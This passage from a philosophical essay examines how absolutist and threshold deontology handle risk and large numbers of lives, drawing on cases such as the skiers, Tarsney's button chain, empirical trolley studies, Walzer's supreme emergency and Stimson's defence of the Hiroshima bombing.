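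Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that these difficulties arise whichever measure of risk a rule uses. A rule that condemns some risky acts but not others, without comparing them to the alternatives, must have a cut-off somewhere, whether in probability, expected harm or some other measure. Such a rule will give one verdict on a series of acts described one by one and another on the same series described as a whole. It also goes wrong when every option is over the cut-off. If a soldier has to fire at one of two men, and one has a 20 percent chance of being innocent and the other a 60 percent chance, the rule condemns both shots equally, although he should obviously fire at the first man.

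### Does intention remove the doubt?

The doctrine of double effect removes one kind of uncertainty, because people can usually tell what they are trying to do even when they can't tell what will happen. An absolutist can apply the ban to a sniper who shoots at a man he knows to be innocent, and not to a driver who might hit a pedestrian, without asking how likely either is to hit someone, because only the sniper is aiming at a death.

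Jackson and Smith object that we cannot be completely certain even of our own intentions, since we may have unconscious ones. Huemer thinks that an absolutist could deal with this by banning only conscious intentions to harm the innocent, but that the doctrine of double effect still leaves doubt about who is innocent. The man who shoots the skier knows that he intends to kill him, but not whether the skier is a murderer.

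Huemer objects to a ban that depends entirely on the agent's mind, forbidding only acts that aim at harming someone innocent. He argues that a terror bomber could say in his defense that he did not care whether the people he killed were innocent. His plan would have worked just as well if everybody in the city had secretly been a soldier, so their innocence was no part of his reason for bombing them. Such a ban would not forbid his bombing or most murders, because murderers seldom need their victims to be innocent.

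Defenders of double effect would surely say that you violate the ban if you intentionally kill people you have good reason to believe are innocent. But then they have to say how good the reason must be, and the same three answers apply. An absolutist can use the doctrine to determine which deaths his ban covers, but he still has to decide how much doubt about the victim's innocence he can accept.

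### Counting victims one at a time

In a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued that a threshold works if the ban rests on what each individual can object to. Each skier can complain about his own 4 percent risk of dying while innocent. No one faces the combined risk of 7.84 percent, so no one can complain about it. The absolutist may therefore shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two. Similarly, a court system that is sure to convict some innocent people may give each innocent person only a small chance of conviction. The same focus on individual complaints leads some contractualists to accept small risks spread over many people.

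The reply works well for the original skiers example. Huemer tests it with another example, called War Options. Joe is a soldier in a just war, and the greatest risk he may impose on any innocent person is 10 percent. He can choose among three tactics, each of which would end the war and save far more people than it killed.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person of dying while innocent | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict with a 10 percent limit |
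|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1 percent | 0.101 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people inside, who are either all non-combatants (10 percent) or all combatants (90 percent) | 10 percent | 50 | Permissible |
| Let a computer choose one of ten cities, each with a million non-combatants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile | 10 percent | 1,000,000 | Permissible |

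Any sensible person would rank the tactics in the opposite order. If Joe had to choose between the brother and the cities, the rule would require him to destroy a city.

An absolutist who also believes in double effect can rule out the missile attack on the cities. He can say that his limit applies only to doubt about whether a target is innocent, and that it never permits a deliberate attack on people whom the attacker knows to be innocent, however he picks them. Joe knows that everybody in the cities is innocent, and he aims to kill a million of them. The computer only hides which million, just as the machine in the lottery hid the name of its victim. This reply doesn't help with the other two tactics, because in both of them Joe is unsure whether his targets are combatants. Moving the limit won't help either, since there can always be one person slightly above it and a crowd slightly below.

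Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to the individual approach with a case in which nobody intends any harm. A man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes, but his car contains a virus that will escape if he drives. The virus will pass harmlessly from person to person until it reaches and kills the one person who is not immune at that moment. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, far lower than the ordinary risk of killing a passenger on the way. The man still may not drive. He would not be aiming at anybody, so an absolutist can condemn the trip as disproportionate without invoking the ban on intentional killing. But then the near-certainty of a death must matter to proportionality, even though each individual's complaint is weak.

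### The shove that may kill

Limits on each person's risk also have trouble when the same person faces a risk repeatedly. The blog post *Probabilistic trolleys* (Pruss, 2022) changes the case of the man on the footbridge. Pushing him in front of the trolley will stop it, but has only a 1 percent chance of killing him and can't injure him in any other way. If nobody pushes him, five people further down the track will certainly die. Many people who would never push a man to certain death would think this push permissible.

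Now suppose that this happens repeatedly, with five new people each time but always the same man on the bridge. On average he will die on the hundredth push, by which time about 500 people will have been saved. But it seemed wrong to push him to a certain death even to save 500. Limiting each person's total risk to 5 percent would not give a satisfying answer. After five pushes the man's total risk is 4.9 percent, and a sixth would raise it to about 5.9 percent, so the sixth group would have to die although their situation is exactly like that of the earlier groups.

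The idea of pushing a different man each time at first appealed to Pruss, because no one person would then bear much risk, although one of them would almost certainly die in the end. But he argues that if we may run a lethal lottery among the bystanders in that way, we may also pick one of 500 bystanders at random and keep pushing him. That hardly differs from pushing the same man all along.

Pruss prefers to question whether the fatal push is intentional killing. Like Moschella, he holds that the person who pushes needs the man's body, not his death. In earlier work Pruss called such an act wrongful "lethal endangerment", and he now considers two possible solutions. The first is that the earlier judgment was mistaken and even the fatal push is permissible. The second is that lethal endangerment is wrong when it saves five people but permissible when it saves five hundred, while intentional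 killing remains wrong however many lives it would save.

On either view the absolutist keeps his ban and needs no probability threshold for applying it to the push. But the ban then covers much less than he probably thought. If the push is only endangerment, so is the surgery in Transplant, which does not strictly require a death either. An absolutist who accepts this could end up permitting the surgeon to kill one patient if the organs would save enough people. The lottery remains forbidden, since the authorities who run it need somebody to die.

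### Scoring rules for absolutists

Other replies use decision theory, which in its standard form ranks acts by the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability. These replies replace the threshold with a score for killing an innocent person.

The simplest idea is to make that score infinitely bad. Martin Smith explains why this fails in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. He imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs. Each will cure a fatal disease, but the chances of a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so the three drugs get the same score, although the doctor should obviously use the safest one.

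A better method gives each act two scores, one for its probability of wronging somebody and one for the good it is likely to do, and uses the second only to break ties in the first. This ranks the drugs correctly, and it treats a series of acts the same way however one describes the series. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, includes it among the rules that meet all his conditions for adequate guidance. But the slightest difference in the risk of doing wrong outweighs any amount of good. If the chance that the skier was innocent were one in a trillion, the absolutist would still have to hold his fire, even if the avalanche would bury a million people. Lee-Stronach therefore combines the method with permission to ignore very small probabilities.

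Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate an absolute ban under uncertainty if the value of saving lives is capped. Such a cap appears in the scoring rule that gave killing an innocent person minus 1,000 and never gave more than 100 for lives saved. Since a tenth of 1,000 is 100, an agent who follows that rule may run a risk of up to 10 percent of killing an innocent person if he can save enough people.

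To apply the rule to the skiers, suppose that saving *n* people is worth 100 × *n* / (*n* + 10), which rises towards 100 as *n* grows but never reaches it.

| | Value of lives saved | Expected cost of killing the innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither skier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 50 | 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 | +10 |
| Shoot both | 66.7 | 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 | −13.3 |
| Kill one person known to be innocent to save a million | just under 100 | 1,000 | about −900 |

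The best choice is to shoot exactly one skier. This involves no contradiction, because whether it is right to shoot the second depends on whether the shooter has already shot the first, and the number of bullets makes no difference. The ban on knowingly killing the innocent also remains absolute.

But the rule avoids the contradiction by valuing the second group of ten at 16.7, although the first ten were worth 50. The people in the second valley could fairly ask why their lives count for a third as much because somebody else has already been rescued. Under this formula, the cap also leads to other odd choices, such as saving 1,000 people for certain instead of taking a 99 percent chance of saving a million. And somebody has to choose the numbers 100 and 1,000, which brings back the arbitrariness of the threshold.

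Lee-Stronach defends caps by arguing that the value of a good result depends on how the agent brings it about. He cites Kant, who thought that nothing else is good without a good will. On this view, someone who tortures a child to make others happy produces little or nothing of moral value, however many people benefit. An absolutist can plausibly say this about torture, but it does not explain why the second ten skiing victims should matter less than the first, when the first rescue may have wronged nobody.

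### Risks too small, or too strange, to count

A strict absolutist can go about ordinary life if he ignores tiny probabilities. But small probabilities add up, and we can divide any large risk into small ones. A bomb that is sure to kill one of a million people gives each of them only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so an agent who ignored each of those chances would ignore a certain death. Martin Smith warns that, at worst, this kind of problem could bring down the whole framework.

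His solution is to measure these risks by abnormality, as he did for toast and Russian roulette. A risk is negligible if the bad outcome would be abnormal enough to need a special explanation, whatever its probability. Abnormality doesn't build up as probability does. If each of two mistakes would need a special explanation, so would the fact that at least one of them had happened.

How much this helps an absolutist depends on his evidence. Suppose several witnesses saw a man commit a murder and his fingerprints are on the knife. If he were innocent, all that evidence against him would need explaining, so a court may ignore that possibility. Now suppose we know only that 96 of the 100 skiers on a mountain are murderers. If the skier we are aiming at were innocent, there would be nothing to explain, so we can't ignore that possibility, even if it is no more likely than in the murder trial.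 This fits a common feeling that bare statistics are not enough to justify killing a particular person.

Smith's measure has a drawback when there are many cases. If a million convictions all rest on evidence as good as the fingerprints, some of them will almost certainly be mistaken. On Smith's measure, a court may ignore this near-certainty too, since each mistake would need its own special explanation. Someone who thinks that near-certain deaths matter just because they are near certain will not accept this.

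### Rules about acts instead of probabilities

Tenenbaum thinks that absolutists should not multiply value by probability. Doing so makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of something as possible, but a person who obeys a rule against killing isn't trying to minimize the number of killings. If lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, for example, it does not follow that an act with a 10 percent chance of being a lie is a tenth as disrespectful.

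Tenenbaum argues that moral rules apply to kinds of action, and that risk changes which kind of action a person is performing. For example, one might hold that a person must never kill, may endanger others only for a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods. These kinds of action need not correspond to levels of probability. He does not know whether holding a baby out of a high window for fresh air is more dangerous than taking a child rafting, but he is fairly confident that only the first counts as wrongly endangering a child.

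He considers an absolute rule against killing, with one exception that allows a person to kill a culpable aggressor in self-defense. To use the exception, a person must know that his target is a culpable aggressor. He must find out if he can, just as a host must ask whether her guest is a vegetarian before she cooks. If the marksman knows that both skiers are murderers, he may shoot both, however many bullets he uses. If he doesn't know, he may shoot neither. The rule contains no probabilities that would have to be added up.

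This reply seems to me the closest to how absolutists actually think, but it has a serious drawback in the skier case. Someone who is 96 percent sure that a skier is a murderer may well not know it, and if there is no time to find out, ten people will die. Tenenbaum also accepts that knowledge may depend on what is at stake. For example, the owner of a llama that never spits may know that it won't spit at a little girl, but may no longer know this once he learns that its saliva would leave her in agony for life. Critics could reasonably suspect that the size of the harm still affects what the ban permits, through the standard for knowledge.

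Series of actions remain a problem for an absolute ban. A soldier may know, each time he fires, that his target is a fighter, and also that in a long enough war he will eventually make a mistake. Tenenbaum does not defend the principle that two rights never make a wrong. In his example, a man brings his dog to a large office where one colleague has a severe allergy. The dog could hurt her only if the two were stuck together in a broken elevator, so an occasional ride is acceptable. But if the man becomes the elevator operator and takes the dog to work every day, he is doing something different and wrong, although each ride is as safe as before. Fighting a war is likewise a different act from firing a shot, and has its own rules. Tenenbaum concedes that if it is never acceptable to endanger civilians significantly in wartime, we will have to accept some form of pacifism.

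*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) gives deontologists a reason to care about degrees of probability. Lazar describes Allie, who demolishes a building for commercial gain and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version she thought there was a 1 percent chance that somebody was there, and in another an 80 percent chance. If she goes ahead at 1 percent, she values not killing an innocent person at no more than 100 times the profit, and at 80 percent, no more than 1.25 times. Her disrespect for Bruce therefore grows roughly in proportion to the risk, which makes the killing a worse wrong. Lazar applies the same reasoning to doubt about whether a victim is liable to be killed.

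If Lazar is right, respect comes in degrees, and so does the wrong of killing under uncertainty. This fits badly with a ban that either applies or doesn't. Huemer would conclude that no reason against killing has infinite weight. A certain wrong would have a large but finite weight, and a 10 percent chance of that wrong would have a tenth of it. This is a moderate view, on which saving enough lives can justify a killing.

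### From a thousand doubtful targets to ten innocent deaths

Tarsney sets out a chain of cases that puts all the replies under pressure. An absolutist who wants to keep his ban has to object to at least one of these steps:

1. A woman may run a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten people for certain.
2. A thousand people may each do the same, independently, with different targets and different people to save. The chance that they kill at least one innocent person is about 99.996 percent.
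3. One woman may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. She may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. She may use a master button that has the same effect as all the others.
6. She may press the master button even if it is the only one.
7. She may press it even if the risks are linked, so that exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent.
8. She may press it even if she knows the names of those ten.

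If she may do all this, it is permissible to kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, and absolutism is false.

Each reply breaks the chain at a different step, and each break is hard to accept. A strict two-score rule rules out step 1. With a cap on the value of lives, the chain breaks at step 3, because the later rescues count for less. Someone who considers each victim separately can accept everything as far as step 7, because each target still has only a 1 percent chance of being innocent. She has to object once she learns the names, but it would be strange if she could make the act permissible by avoiding finding out. Tarsney thinks step 6 is the least implausible place to stop, for the same reason that he treats a forced double shot differently from two free ones.

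An absolutist who accepts double effect can say something else about step 8. Even once the woman knows who the ten are, she need not be aiming at them. She presses the button to stop the other 990 and would spare the ten if she could, so their deaths may be a side effect, like those of the civilians beside the factory. In that case the end of the chain is compatible with a ban on intentional killing.

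The harder case for the absolutist is step 7, where she knows that exactly ten of her targets are innocent, but not which ten. She aims at all of them, so she knows that she will intentionally kill ten innocent people. A state that executes a thousand prisoners, each with a 1 percent chance of being innocent, is in nearly the same position. An absolutist can give up the death penalty in response, as many people have done for other reasons. Giving up every war in which soldiers fire at a thousand men who all look like fighters is much harder.

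## Can the number of lives saved ever justify intentional killing?

An absolutist who cannot accept pacifism might decide that he was wrong to say "never", a word most people are reluctant to use in extreme cases. The philosopher Christa Johnson contrasts the surgeon in Transplant, whom she calls Leona, with Janik, who could kill one bystander to save millions. Many people think that Leona must not kill but find it hard to believe the same of Janik.

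### Four answers

A consequentialist thinks both may kill if the total result is better. Each of the five patients has as much to lose as the healthy person, so a surgeon who refuses to kill the healthy person lets four more people die than necessary. Consequentialists often add that real surgeons should follow a firm rule against such killings, because their estimates may be wrong and frightened patients would avoid hospitals. Alexander and Moore object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this does not explain why anyone should follow the rule when breaking it would clearly do more good.

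An absolutist thinks that no number of lives saved can justify intentionally killing an innocent person. He can agree that millions of deaths are a catastrophe, but he denies that preventing deaths is all that morality requires. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done even if the world perishes. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, suggests that such bans exist because a person who deliberately kills an innocent sets his will against a basic good, the victim's life. Saving more people does not change what the killer is doing to the victim.

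Moderate deontologists think that killing someone is much worse than failing to prevent a death, but that it is justified if it saves enough lives.

Threshold deontologists think the ban on intentional killing applies in full until enough lives are at stake, and then gives way. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes the version Michael Moore defends, in which consequentialist principles take over beyond the threshold, so that killing an innocent person becomes permissible or even mandatory. Many philosophers use "moderate" and "threshold" for the same view, but weighing the ban against the lives saved can lead to different choices than applying it in full up to a threshold.

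### Should the numbers count?

All of these answers except the absolutist's assume that five deaths are worse than one. John Taurek questioned this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Most people would give it to the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He reasoned that each of the five stands to lose his own life, just as the one does, and nobody stands to lose five lives.

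If Taurek is right, the number of people saved can never justify a killing, because more deaths are no worse than fewer. But Alexander and Moore point out that his view would also remove the reason to turn a trolley away from five people towards one, and the reason not to turn it from one towards five. Few deontologists accept this. Many would save the larger group to acknowledge the importance of each extra person, while others would hold a lottery that gave the larger group a better chance.

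Another argument is based on risk. Suppose the six patients do not yet know which of them needs the full dose. A policy of saving the five gives each patient a five-in-six chance of living, while a coin toss gives each only one in two, so all of them have reason to want the larger number saved. However, the same reasoning would lead them to accept a scheme that killed one of them at random to save the other five. A deontologist who uses this argument needs some other reason for refusing to kill.

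### Killing one to save 5, 50 or 5,000

Suppose someone can save a group of people only by killing one innocent bystander. To use invented numbers, a moderate deontologist might count the intentional killing as heavily as 30 deaths, and a threshold deontologist might permit it when at least 1,000 lives are at stake.

| People saved | Consequentialist | Moderate deontologist | Threshold deontologist | Absolutist |
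|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kill: 5 − 1 = +4 | Don't kill: 5 − 30 = −25 | Don't kill: below 1,000 | Don't kill |
| 50 | Kill: 50 − 1 = +49 | Kill: 50 − 30 = +20 | Don't kill: below 1,000 | Don't kill |
| 5,000 | Kill: 5,000 − 1 = +4,999 | Kill: 5,000 − 30 = +4,970 | Kill: ban lifted | Don't kill |

The moderate and the threshold deontologist disagree about saving 50 people only because of the numbers chosen for them. If the threshold were also 30, they would agree on every row. They differ more deeply when an agent can choose how many people to kill.

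Suppose 5,000 people are in danger. Killing one bystander would save 4,900 of them, and killing 100 bystanders would save them all. The first plan leaves 101 people dead and the second leaves 100. If consequentialism takes over completely above the threshold, the threshold deontologist must kill 100 bystanders instead of one to reduce the total number of deaths by one. The moderate counts each killing as 30 deaths, so he scores the first plan as 100 + 30 = 130 and the second as 100 × 30 = 3,000. He therefore kills one bystander and accepts that 100 of the people in danger will die.

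Threshold deontologists can avoid this result, since they have not settled how to reason above the threshold. Alexander and Moore describe a sliding-scale version, in which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. If the scale required 30 lives saved for every person killed, it would give the same verdicts as the moderate's weight. They warn that a sliding scale may amount to consequentialism with extra weight on the agent's own acts. But an ordinary consequentialist would never count a killing as worse because he did it himself.

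### Where should the line go?

Alexander's main complaint is that thresholds are arbitrary. According to Moore's summary of the charge in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), deontologists desperate to avoid counterexamples have borrowed something alien to their theory. Ellis (1992) develops a similar objection in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. Terrorists threaten to kill one hostage unless you murder somebody else. In the next case they hold two hostages, then three, and so on up to a plane with 400 people. A deontologist who thinks the first murder wrong and the last one right must change his verdict somewhere. But he seems unable to give a reason for changing it at 27 hostages rather than 26, and the difference between right and wrong should not be arbitrary. Ellis quotes Thomas Nagel suggesting fifty deaths as a large enough evil, but Nagel meant the number only as an illustration.

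The most popular reply is that "enough lives" is vague, like "bald". No single hair makes the difference, but some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, murder might become gradually less wrong as the number of hostages rises. Ellis answers that this removes the sharp line but not the arbitrariness, because the deontologist still cannot say why the gray area runs from 50 to 60 and not from 7 to 20. People's agreement about clear cases fixes roughly where red shades into orange, but Ellis thinks such agreement cannot settle a moral question, since anyone must be able to ask whether their whole society is mistaken.

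Ellis contrasts murder with speeding. A driver taking a heart-attack patient to the hospital may break the speed limit, and we have some idea by how much, because the limit and the excuse both concern people's safety. A deontologist's ban on murder has no such aim to compare with the lives at stake. Ellis suggests that we think of moral requirements as like laws, which have purposes. Legislators can work out a sensible range from a law's purpose and then choose a point within it.

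This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know the exact number, but less so for someone who claims only that the first murder is wrong and the last one right. People often compare unlike things, such as a friend's feelings and a better job, without an exchange rate, and they can still be sure about the extreme cases. Ellis finds it hard to see how an act's intrinsic wrongness could be weighed against its results, but that does not show that it can't be done. Absolutism would not avoid arbitrary lines either, because an absolutist has to decide how probable it must be that an act falls under the ban.

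Alexander also noticed a strange result just below a threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, you may not kill a bystander to save them. But if you pull one more person into danger, you may kill the bystander to save all 1,000. One could avoid this by counting only people who were in danger anyway. But if the thousandth person wanders into danger by himself, that one additional life still turns a killing that was as wrong as any other murder into one that is permissible or even required.

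The moderate's weight does not produce such a jump. If a killing counts as heavily as 30 deaths, saving 29 people is not quite a good enough reason to kill one, and saving 31 barely is. The verdict still changes at 30, but a wrong choice near that number would be only slightly wrong. This seems a good reason to prefer a weight to a threshold.

In a thesis defending moderate deontology, Cook responds to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary by proposing to locate them through a democratic appeal to commonsense intuitions. Ellis would say that a vote cannot settle the matter, but even a deontologist who agrees with Ellis might want to know what people think.

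### What people say when the numbers change

In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues argue that psychologists have overlooked threshold views because they nearly always ask about killing one person to save five. The psychologists then classify people who say yes as consequentialists and people who say no as absolutists, although either group might answer differently if the numbers changed.

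*Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this. In the first study, 110 online volunteers read about Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack only with a plan that requires a bystander's death. Each volunteer read one version of the story and rated, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that Harry should carry out the plan.

| Harry's plan | Average rating | Share who thought he should act |
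|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | −2.2 | 27 percent |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 0.1 | 48 percent |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 2.2 | 80 percent |
| Take a 2 percent chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 2.0 | 82 percent |

A strict consequentialist would approve of every plan, and an absolutist would reject at least the first three. If everyone were one or the other, the share in favor would be about the same in the first three rows. So some people must care about the number of lives saved without thinking it is all that matters.

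In another study, 135 people considered killing 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200. The average ratings were −0.2, 0.0 and 0.3, which did not differ significantly, although the net number of lives saved rose from one to a hundred. Participants seemed to care about the ratio of lives saved to lives taken, not the difference. Ryazanov and colleagues interpret this as threshold deontology, but the result fits a finite weight or a sliding scale better than a fixed threshold. Someone who counts a killing as heavily as 30 deaths requires saving 30 lives for each person killed, whatever the scale. With a fixed threshold, a plan that saved 200 people should have been easier to accept than one that saved two. The evidence is not decisive, because the study could detect only fairly large effects.

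The researchers then tried a more detailed story. A missile is heading for a house, and Bob can destroy it with a rocket whose explosion will kill people in a field below. Again the ratio was always two to one, and between 77 and 80 percent of the 129 participants thought Bob should fire, compared with roughly half in the story about Harry. The researchers suggest that people are more willing to act in concrete situations than in abstract ones. But the stories also differ in that Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, whereas Bob's rocket would work equally well if the field were empty. A supporter of double effect would have predicted the same gap, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

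The two larger experiments on risk in the same paper both used the missile story, so they tested judgments about foreseen deaths, not intended ones. In one, 616 people judged plans that would certainly save a group but might kill others. When the expected number of deaths stayed the same, their probability made no clear difference. For example, 86 percent would kill one person for certain to save five, and 92 percent would take a 1 percent chance of killing a hundred.

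The probability mattered a great deal when the rescue was uncertain. In the other experiment, which had 603 participants, 93 percent of those asked about killing one person to save five for certain approved. Only 44 percent approved of killing one person to remove a 1 percent chance that the missile would kill 500, although the expected saving was also five lives. Participants were wary of trading a certain death for an uncertain benefit, which is usually what a government proposes when it kills to prevent future deaths.

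The level of risk that victims end up with also influences judgments. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (2021), Ryazanov and colleagues asked 1,019 people about plans that changed somebody's risk of dying by 25 percentage points. About half of them considered saving two people for certain by raising the risk to four bystanders. Every version of this plan caused one expected death, but support fell as the bystanders' final risk rose:

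| Change in the four bystanders' risk of death | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 percent | 1.6 |
| 25 to 50 percent | 1.2 |
| 50 to 75 percent | 0.9 |
| 75 to 100 percent | −0.6 |

In a later study, participants had to choose between raising one group's risk of death from 0 to 95 percent and raising another group's from 95 to 100 percent. With four people in each group, the first option adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second only 0.2, but participants showed no significant preference. Many people apparently think it is especially bad to make a death certain. Nelkin and colleagues admit that no existing deontological theory explains this pattern. They also report that people who compare two plans side by side prefer a 25 percent chance of killing four bystanders to killing one for certain, but people who see only one of the plans rate them almost equally.

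Reading a threshold off these figures, as Cook's proposal might suggest, would be unwise. Nearly half the participants would let Harry kill one person to save two, but few people in Hauser and Cushman's large trolley study would let someone push a man off a footbridge to save five. The vagueness of Harry's "plan" may explain much of the gap. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* also showed, in seven studies with 968 participants, that people can replace the outcomes stated in a story with their own estimates of what would happen. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found that people's ranking of two killings can reverse when researchers ask the question differently.

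### One killing to prevent five

Both moderate and threshold deontologists forbid some killings that would prevent a larger number of killings. Suppose that five murderers are each about to kill a different victim, and a man called Protagonist can stop them all only by killing a sixth person. A moderate deontologist with a weight of 30 and a threshold deontologist with a threshold of 1,000 would both forbid him to do it. Bruns (2021) discusses this as the paradox of deontology. It seems odd for people who think murder is so terrible to forbid one murder that would prevent five.

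One reply is that the rule forbids each person to murder but does not require anyone to minimize the number of murders. Similarly, a parent may have a duty to save her own child even if she could save two strangers instead. Critics find this self-regarding, because Protagonist seems to care more about his own innocence than about five people's lives.

Another reply concerns the victim. Frances Kamm has argued that a ban on killing gives people a special status, inviolability. If Protagonist were allowed to kill the sixth person, nobody would have it, because others would be allowed to kill anyone for a good enough purpose. The five murders would not take this status away, because people can still have a right that someone wrongly violates. This is a better answer than the one about clean hands, but inviolability does little to help the five people who are about to die.

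*The Cost of Constraints* (2021) presses the point by asking what Protagonist should hope for. The argument compares four possible outcomes:

- If the ban is right, he should prefer the five murders to killing one person and preventing them.
- He should greatly prefer killing one and preventing five murders to killing one and failing to prevent any.
- Killing someone in a failed rescue is no worse than killing someone for fun while the other five murders go ahead.

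It follows that he should greatly prefer five murders to six. But these outcomes differ by only one murder, so it seems this preference should be weaker than his preference for a successful rescue over a failed one, which differ by five. A deontologist can reply that he has a special reason to care about the sixth murder, because he would commit it himself. He could also reject the first step, since a person can accept that he must not kill and still wish that something had stopped the murders.

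Governments face a similar question about statistical deaths. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, the state may be morally required to carry them out. *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* replies that an execution is a purposeful killing and an unjustified punishment, and that a government does not commit the same wrong when it fails to deter a murder. It adds that even a threshold deontologist need not accept the death penalty, even if it is proven to deter murder.

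### Nagel on war and massacre

In *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War, Thomas Nagel distinguished utilitarians, who are mainly concerned with what will happen, from absolutists, who are mainly concerned with what they themselves are doing. He thought that both concerns are genuine and that neither can be reduced to the other, and he doubted that a theory could settle the conflict between them by ranking one above the other.

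Nagel based the absolutist's concern on how people may treat one another. In his view, anyone who treats a person with hostility should be able to justify it to them by pointing to something about them. A rescuer who leaves one man in a burning building to save several others can explain this to the man he leaves. A soldier can tell an enemy soldier that one of them has to die. But nobody could seriously tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to be burned to give their government a reason to surrender.

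Nagel allowed that an absolutist restriction may become impossible to keep to when the reasons for breaking it are overwhelming and extremely certain. But he thought the person who breaks it still cannot justify himself to his victim. In some situations, he thought, every available choice might be wrong, and it would be naive to assume that every moral problem has a solution.

Nagel's view differs from a threshold view, on which the ban on intentional killing has no force once enough lives are at stake. If someone kills one person to save 5,000, a threshold deontologist must say he did nothing wrong, and a moderate must say he did the right thing at a high moral cost. Nagel can say he wronged the victim and could not have avoided doing wrong. Ellis objects that views like this only move the problem, because we still need to know when a wrong act becomes one that a person has to do. Ellis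 is right, and Nagel's account doesn't much help someone who has to decide. But it does explain why a person who was sure he had to kill might still feel he owed something to the victim's family.

### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) argues that armies must not attack civilians deliberately, even to shorten a war or reduce the total number of deaths. Walzer's threshold for an exception is a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent, meaning that the country is close to defeat and has no other effective way to resist. It must also be of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Both conditions must hold, so the exception does not cover a country that faces imminent but ordinary defeat, or one that still has time to fight a horrifying enemy by permissible means.

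Walzer thought that Britain arguably met both conditions after France fell in 1940. Nazism was an exceptional evil, Britain had no major ally in Europe, and bombers were its only means of striking at Germany itself. An official study in 1941 found that, of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Bombers that inaccurate could still find cities, though not factories. Walzer was therefore prepared, with hesitation, to accept attacks on German cities in this period. But by 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and there were other ways to resist Hitler. Walzer condemned the later raids, which continued until 1945 and killed most of the German civilians who died in the bombing.

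Walzer's threshold is a threat to the survival of a political community, not a number of lives, so he does not have to explain why the line falls at 1,000 deaths and not at 900. But it is not obvious why a community's survival should matter more than the number of people killed. Walzer denied that an individual may kill a bystander to save his own life, yet he allowed communities to kill bystanders to survive. The philosopher Tony Coady has objected that this favors states over other groups, such as a persecuted people without an army, whose members might face equally terrible threats.

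Leaders also cannot be sure that intentional killing will save lives. Walzer described the decision to bomb cities as a wager, in which leaders commit a definite crime to try to prevent an immeasurable evil. In 1940 nobody could know whether bombing would save Britain, and the early raids did little damage to Germany's war effort. A leader who believes his country faces extinction is badly placed to judge whether attacking civilians will help.

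Like Nagel, Walzer did not think that necessity removes the wrong. Leaders who order such attacks override the rights of the people they kill and bear guilt for it, even if they had to act. Walzer saw the British government's reluctance to honor Arthur Harris, who led the bombing campaign, as a rough way of acknowledging this. Under his two conditions, a government that is winning a war cannot claim a supreme emergency, however many lives it expects to save by ending the war sooner.

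## Was the atomic bombing of Hiroshima justified by the lives it was expected to save?

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and another on Nagasaki on August 9, and Japan offered to surrender the next day. The United States was already winning the war, so its leaders could not have pleaded a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense. Their defenders have argued mainly that the bombings saved more lives than they took. If the war would otherwise have killed far more people than the two bombs did, a consequentialist should approve of the bombings, and a threshold deontologist may have to as well.

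### The argument from lives saved

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War who recommended using the bomb, made the best-known case for it in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (*Harper's Magazine*, 1947). He wrote that American forces planned to tighten the blockade of Japan, bomb it more heavily, land on the southern island of Kyushu in November 1945, and invade the main island of Honshu the following spring. Japan still had about five million men under arms. Stimson expected the main fighting to last until late 1946 at the earliest, and his advisers had told him that American forces alone might suffer over a million casualties. He expected Japanese losses to be much larger.

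He believed that only a "tremendous shock" would make the Emperor and his advisers surrender, and that such a shock would save many times as many lives, American and Japanese, as it took. He admitted that the bombs had killed over a hundred thousand people, but called this destruction "our least abhorrent choice". Malloy (2007), in *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’*, reports that McGeorge Bundy assembled the article from drafts by several people who had worked on the bomb.

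Stimson also pointed out that the bombs replaced other ways of killing civilians. In March 1945 American planes had burned much of Tokyo, killing as many as 100,000 people, and he thought further fire raids before November would have killed more people than the few atomic bombs available.

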